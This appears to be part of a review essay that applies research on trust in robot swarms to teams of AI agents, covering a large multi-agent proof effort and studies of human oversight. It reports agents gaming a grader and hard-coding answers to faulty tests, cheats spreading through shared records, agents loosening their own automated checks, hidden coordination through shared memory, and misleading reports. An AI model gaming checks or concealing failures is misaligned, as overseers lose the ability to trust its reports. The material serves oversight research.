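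For a swarm that adapts to its operator, the newer view works better than a model in which only the operator's trust changes. An operator who keeps overriding the robots, for instance, may never see what they can do. But the newer view is harder to test. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, it remains conceptual, and few researchers have tried to build models from it.

Lee has also returned to how small interactions shape a group, this time with people as the agents. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated teams whose members use automation and talk to each other about it. In the simulation, members' trust levels stayed apart, and small disturbances could lead to different outcomes, which was consistent with data from real people. Earlier research had assumed that members' trust would become more alike, but most of those studies lasted only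 hours or days.

On a long space mission, one crew member might come to trust the automation too much while another trusts it too little, even though the crew's average trust looks about right. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefings or a shared display of how the automation is performing.

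## How far the argument fits teams of AI agents

Besides robots, Lee had in mind swarms of programs that would gather documents and work out with the user how to group them. He called the set of categories that takes shape during the search an "emergent ontology".

An investigator's search for documents about a factory accident might begin with the categories "equipment" and "staff" and end with "repairs that managers postponed", because the agents kept finding documents that belonged together. Lee thought the agents would face the same trade-off between speed and thoroughness as foraging ants.

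Lee had simple programs in mind. His paper does not discuss language models or agents that deceive their operators. Both matter for today's AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that carry out multi-step tasks.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents took about 88 hours to prove that a fluid that starts at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

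According to OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. They asked some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to disprove it. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through the run.

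Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group, then used these to write new instructions. These steps closely resemble Lee's two settings for a swarm, because the separate groups kept the search varied and pooling the best ideas worked like positive feedback. The order also suits ant-like robots, which should explore widely before they concentrate on one trail. But OpenAI did not report a comparison run without these steps, so it is unclear how much they helped. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so a comparison run is unlikely.

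No person could have followed the work in detail. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem, more than 500 a minute on average, and produced about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, put adult reading speed at roughly 5.3 tokens a second. At that speed, one person would need nearly 780 years to read all the tokens. OpenAI mentions monitoring but doesn't say how many people took part or whether any agent led the others.

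The staff could know the proof was right without reading everything, because Lean could check it regardless of how the agents had behaved. Few jobs have such a strict check. Programmers, for example, usually rely on tests that cover only some of what a program might do, and the tests themselves can be wrong.

### How one cheat spreads

The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation with a weaker check, in which an automatic grader marked 100 agents' work on mathematics problems. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread through a shared library within 27 minutes.

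Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 preregistered experiments (with the design and analysis fixed in advance), using about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. For instance, the test might require 7 when the right answer was 6. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned 7.

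When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The 94% and 4% figures seem to come from teams whose records built up as they worked, so Vaid did not decide which agents saw a cheat. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more new ones. The same caution applies to Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

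The evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind more than 16,000 of the agents:

| What Vaid changed | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Showed one accepted cheat in the record instead of none | 44% | 96% |
| Added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
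| Had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat (cheat not labelled as accepted) | 64% | 21% |
| Had honest agents post warnings in a network of 256 (after three rounds) | 30% | 12% |

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because Vaid's instructions told the team members that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 44% of them cheated. Only 6% of team members cheated when they had an empty record and weren't told this. So the first cheats came mostly from how Vaid described the rules, and much less from being in a team.

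An accepted cheat can start positive feedback, because it makes the next agent more likely to cheat, and that agent's code then joins the record. This effect builds up much faster than an ant trail usually would, so an operator who waits for a trend to appear may be too late. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheats to 86% with one and 94% with three.

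Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too, because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings worked better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

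Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid gave the networks of 256 agents a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

A tester who gave each agent a problem and nothing else would have missed most of this cheating. That supports Lee's claim that a group's behaviour is not an intuitive extension of its members' behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from real incidents that safety properties often don't carry over from single agents to groups.

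Yet in many of the experiments, Vaid tested one agent and planted a record to stand in for its team. Like the formula for ants choosing a path, these tests show how one member reacts to traces left by others, which determines the direction of the group's behaviour. Group behaviour may therefore be easier to predict than Lee feared if testers know which traces matter, but in a more complicated system they may not. Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) and concluded that some behaviour appears only when agents work together and is hard to attribute to any one of them.

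### How closely people watch

A supervisor would have to notice a cheat like the one in DeepMind's simulation within minutes to stop it. Developers rarely watch their agents that closely, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' own company.

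The interviewed developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They also planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it in progress, and reviewed the result. These overlap with the supervisor's jobs Sheridan listed in 1984. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), another study of developers, starts from Sheridan's framework. Watching in progress was rare, perhaps because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People with longer tasks might watch more.

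Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and there was a lot of it, so they took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed.

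These are sensible ways to save time, but relying on tests would fail badly in Vaid's experiments, where the cheating code passes them and the honest code fails. Agreement between two agents is also weaker evidence if both have read the same shared record.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. This resembles the poor resolution that Lee and See described, in which trust changes too little as a system's ability changes.

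People may also get worse at oversight the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an overseer who must approve one request after another stops reading them. They add that the agent takes over the work that kept the person's skills and knowledge of the situation fresh, so the person is least prepared when something goes wrong. They also warn that poor oversight could feed back into the training of later models. Their remedies include pauses for thought, rotating overseers, and training people to recognise their own fatigue.

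This is a position paper that draws on other people's findings, including studies of people using chatbots for ordinary tasks. One of its sources, the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, shares an author with it. The paper's account of why attention fades is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly attention fades when someone supervises a team of agents.

It's also unclear how many AI agents one person can supervise. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. The most any of them had run was eight, except for one who could send small, separate jobs to 20. In an experiment with 16 developers, a planning tool and dashboard raised the rate at which they completed tasks by 63%. They supervised about one more agent at peak, but did not feel significantly more in control.

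That experiment varied the tools and let the developers choose how many agents to use. No published experiment seems to have given people 3, 10 and 30 AI agents and measured what they missed, as Kolling and colleagues did with different numbers of robots. Most of these developers were also not supervising a swarm. Their agents worked in separate sessions, and the developer carried information between them and prevented conflicts, as in the simplest of Lee's three situations. Their difficulties show how scarce attention is, but provide little evidence about emergent behaviour.

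A larger team may have to check much of its own work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who caught each corrected error in three experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could better judge whether the results made scientific sense, often by looking at plots. This division of work may be a good use of the person's limited attention, but it relies on agents reporting each other's mistakes and not copying them.

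### Coordination without a lead agent

Some AI agents already coordinate through traces in a shared environment, as Lee's ant-like robots would. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes about 30 agents that maintain a security tool through GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes. No lead agent assigns the work. Each agent starts on a schedule, reads what is there, does one limited task and stops. One might report a bug, another might read the report and write a fix, and a third might review the fix.

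After the agents started, merged code changes rose from 2.2 to about 35 a day. At least 25 of the 450 problems the system marked as fixed had incorrect fixes, and seven of those fixes reached users before anyone corrected them.

The case shows that 30 agents can keep a project going without a lead agent. Jiang and Lysenko acknowledge that they had no version with a lead agent for comparison, so the case can't show whether agents do better without one. The operators also introduced the agents over 11 days and changed the agents' instructions 16 times, so the rise in merged changes may have several causes.

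Besides taking over the repairs, the agents filed 95% of the 704 new problem reports and wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automatic checks, seven of which loosened the checks. People still had to approve changes, but one reviewer approved 502 without requesting any edits, and probably let through most of the incorrect fixes. This comes close to Lee's emergent function allocation, since the agents increasingly determined what work there was and how to check it. But it was partly planned, because the operators had told agents to look for bugs and improve the checks.

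Agents may coordinate in this way even if nobody asks them to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes experiments in which two of four agents each held half the information needed for a calculation. All four could store notes, but the instructions did not mention that the storage was shared or ask them to work together. Agents could still coordinate through the storage, and a second researcher found the same after rebuilding the experiment independently. An operator who turns off messages between agents may therefore not stop them from influencing each other.

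### Where the comparison breaks down

An ant-like robot follows rules that someone wrote in advance. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that today's AI agents instead work out what to do from a goal, their memory and their tools. A researcher can write a formula for how an ant chooses between two paths, but there is no such formula for an agent that can come up with options it wasn't given.

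A single AI agent can also do much more good or harm than a single ant. Lee expected large groups of simple robots to be reliable because losing a few would hardly matter. That reasoning works if failures are independent. A faulty sensor on one of two hundred robots loses the group only a few samples. But if one AI agent finds a way to cheat, the others may read its work and copy it. A larger team then has more agents that might find the trick and more that might copy it.

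Many teams also have a lead agent. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* describes a common design in which a central agent assigns tasks and combines the results. The operator of such a team can deal mainly with one agent, much as the OFFSET commander dealt with the dispatcher. This arrangement is closer to ordinary supervisory control than to Lee's swarm, and the operator depends on what the lead agent reports.

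Unlike the robots, an AI agent can explain itself in words. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. A pilot may misunderstand an autopilot, but the autopilot doesn't generate convincing explanations of what it did. Lee's account of trust doesn't cover misleading explanations. An operator who bases trust on an agent's explanations needs some independent way to check them.

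But language also gives a team a way to correct itself, which foraging robots would lack. In one of Vaid's experiments, two warnings reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 2. An operator could have agents post such warnings before the system accepts any work.

Operators of AI agents can seldom adjust positive feedback or randomness directly, but they can influence the whole group in other ways. They can decide which agents see each other's work, as OpenAI did, or withhold the "accepted" label until code passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. They can change how often agents run, which Jiang and Lysenko plan to test. They can also change the size of the team and how its members communicate. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that both substantially affected results, and that past a certain point, extra agents raised costs and made performance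 worse.

Lee's idea of steering the group still applies to teams of AI agents if "settings" includes choices like these, although nobody can yet predict their effects as precisely as a formula for ants would allow. His claim that groups need their own tests also applies. His expectation that more agents make a group more reliable holds only if the agents don't spread each other's mistakes.

Lee's advice to watch both the group and its members may matter even more for AI agents. In 2009 Lee and Seppelt favoured feedback about the group, which makes sense when no single robot matters much. But if AI agents were copying a cheat from one another, a chart of completed tasks would still look excellent, because each use of the cheat would count as a success. To catch the first use, the operator would need an alert about a single agent's work.
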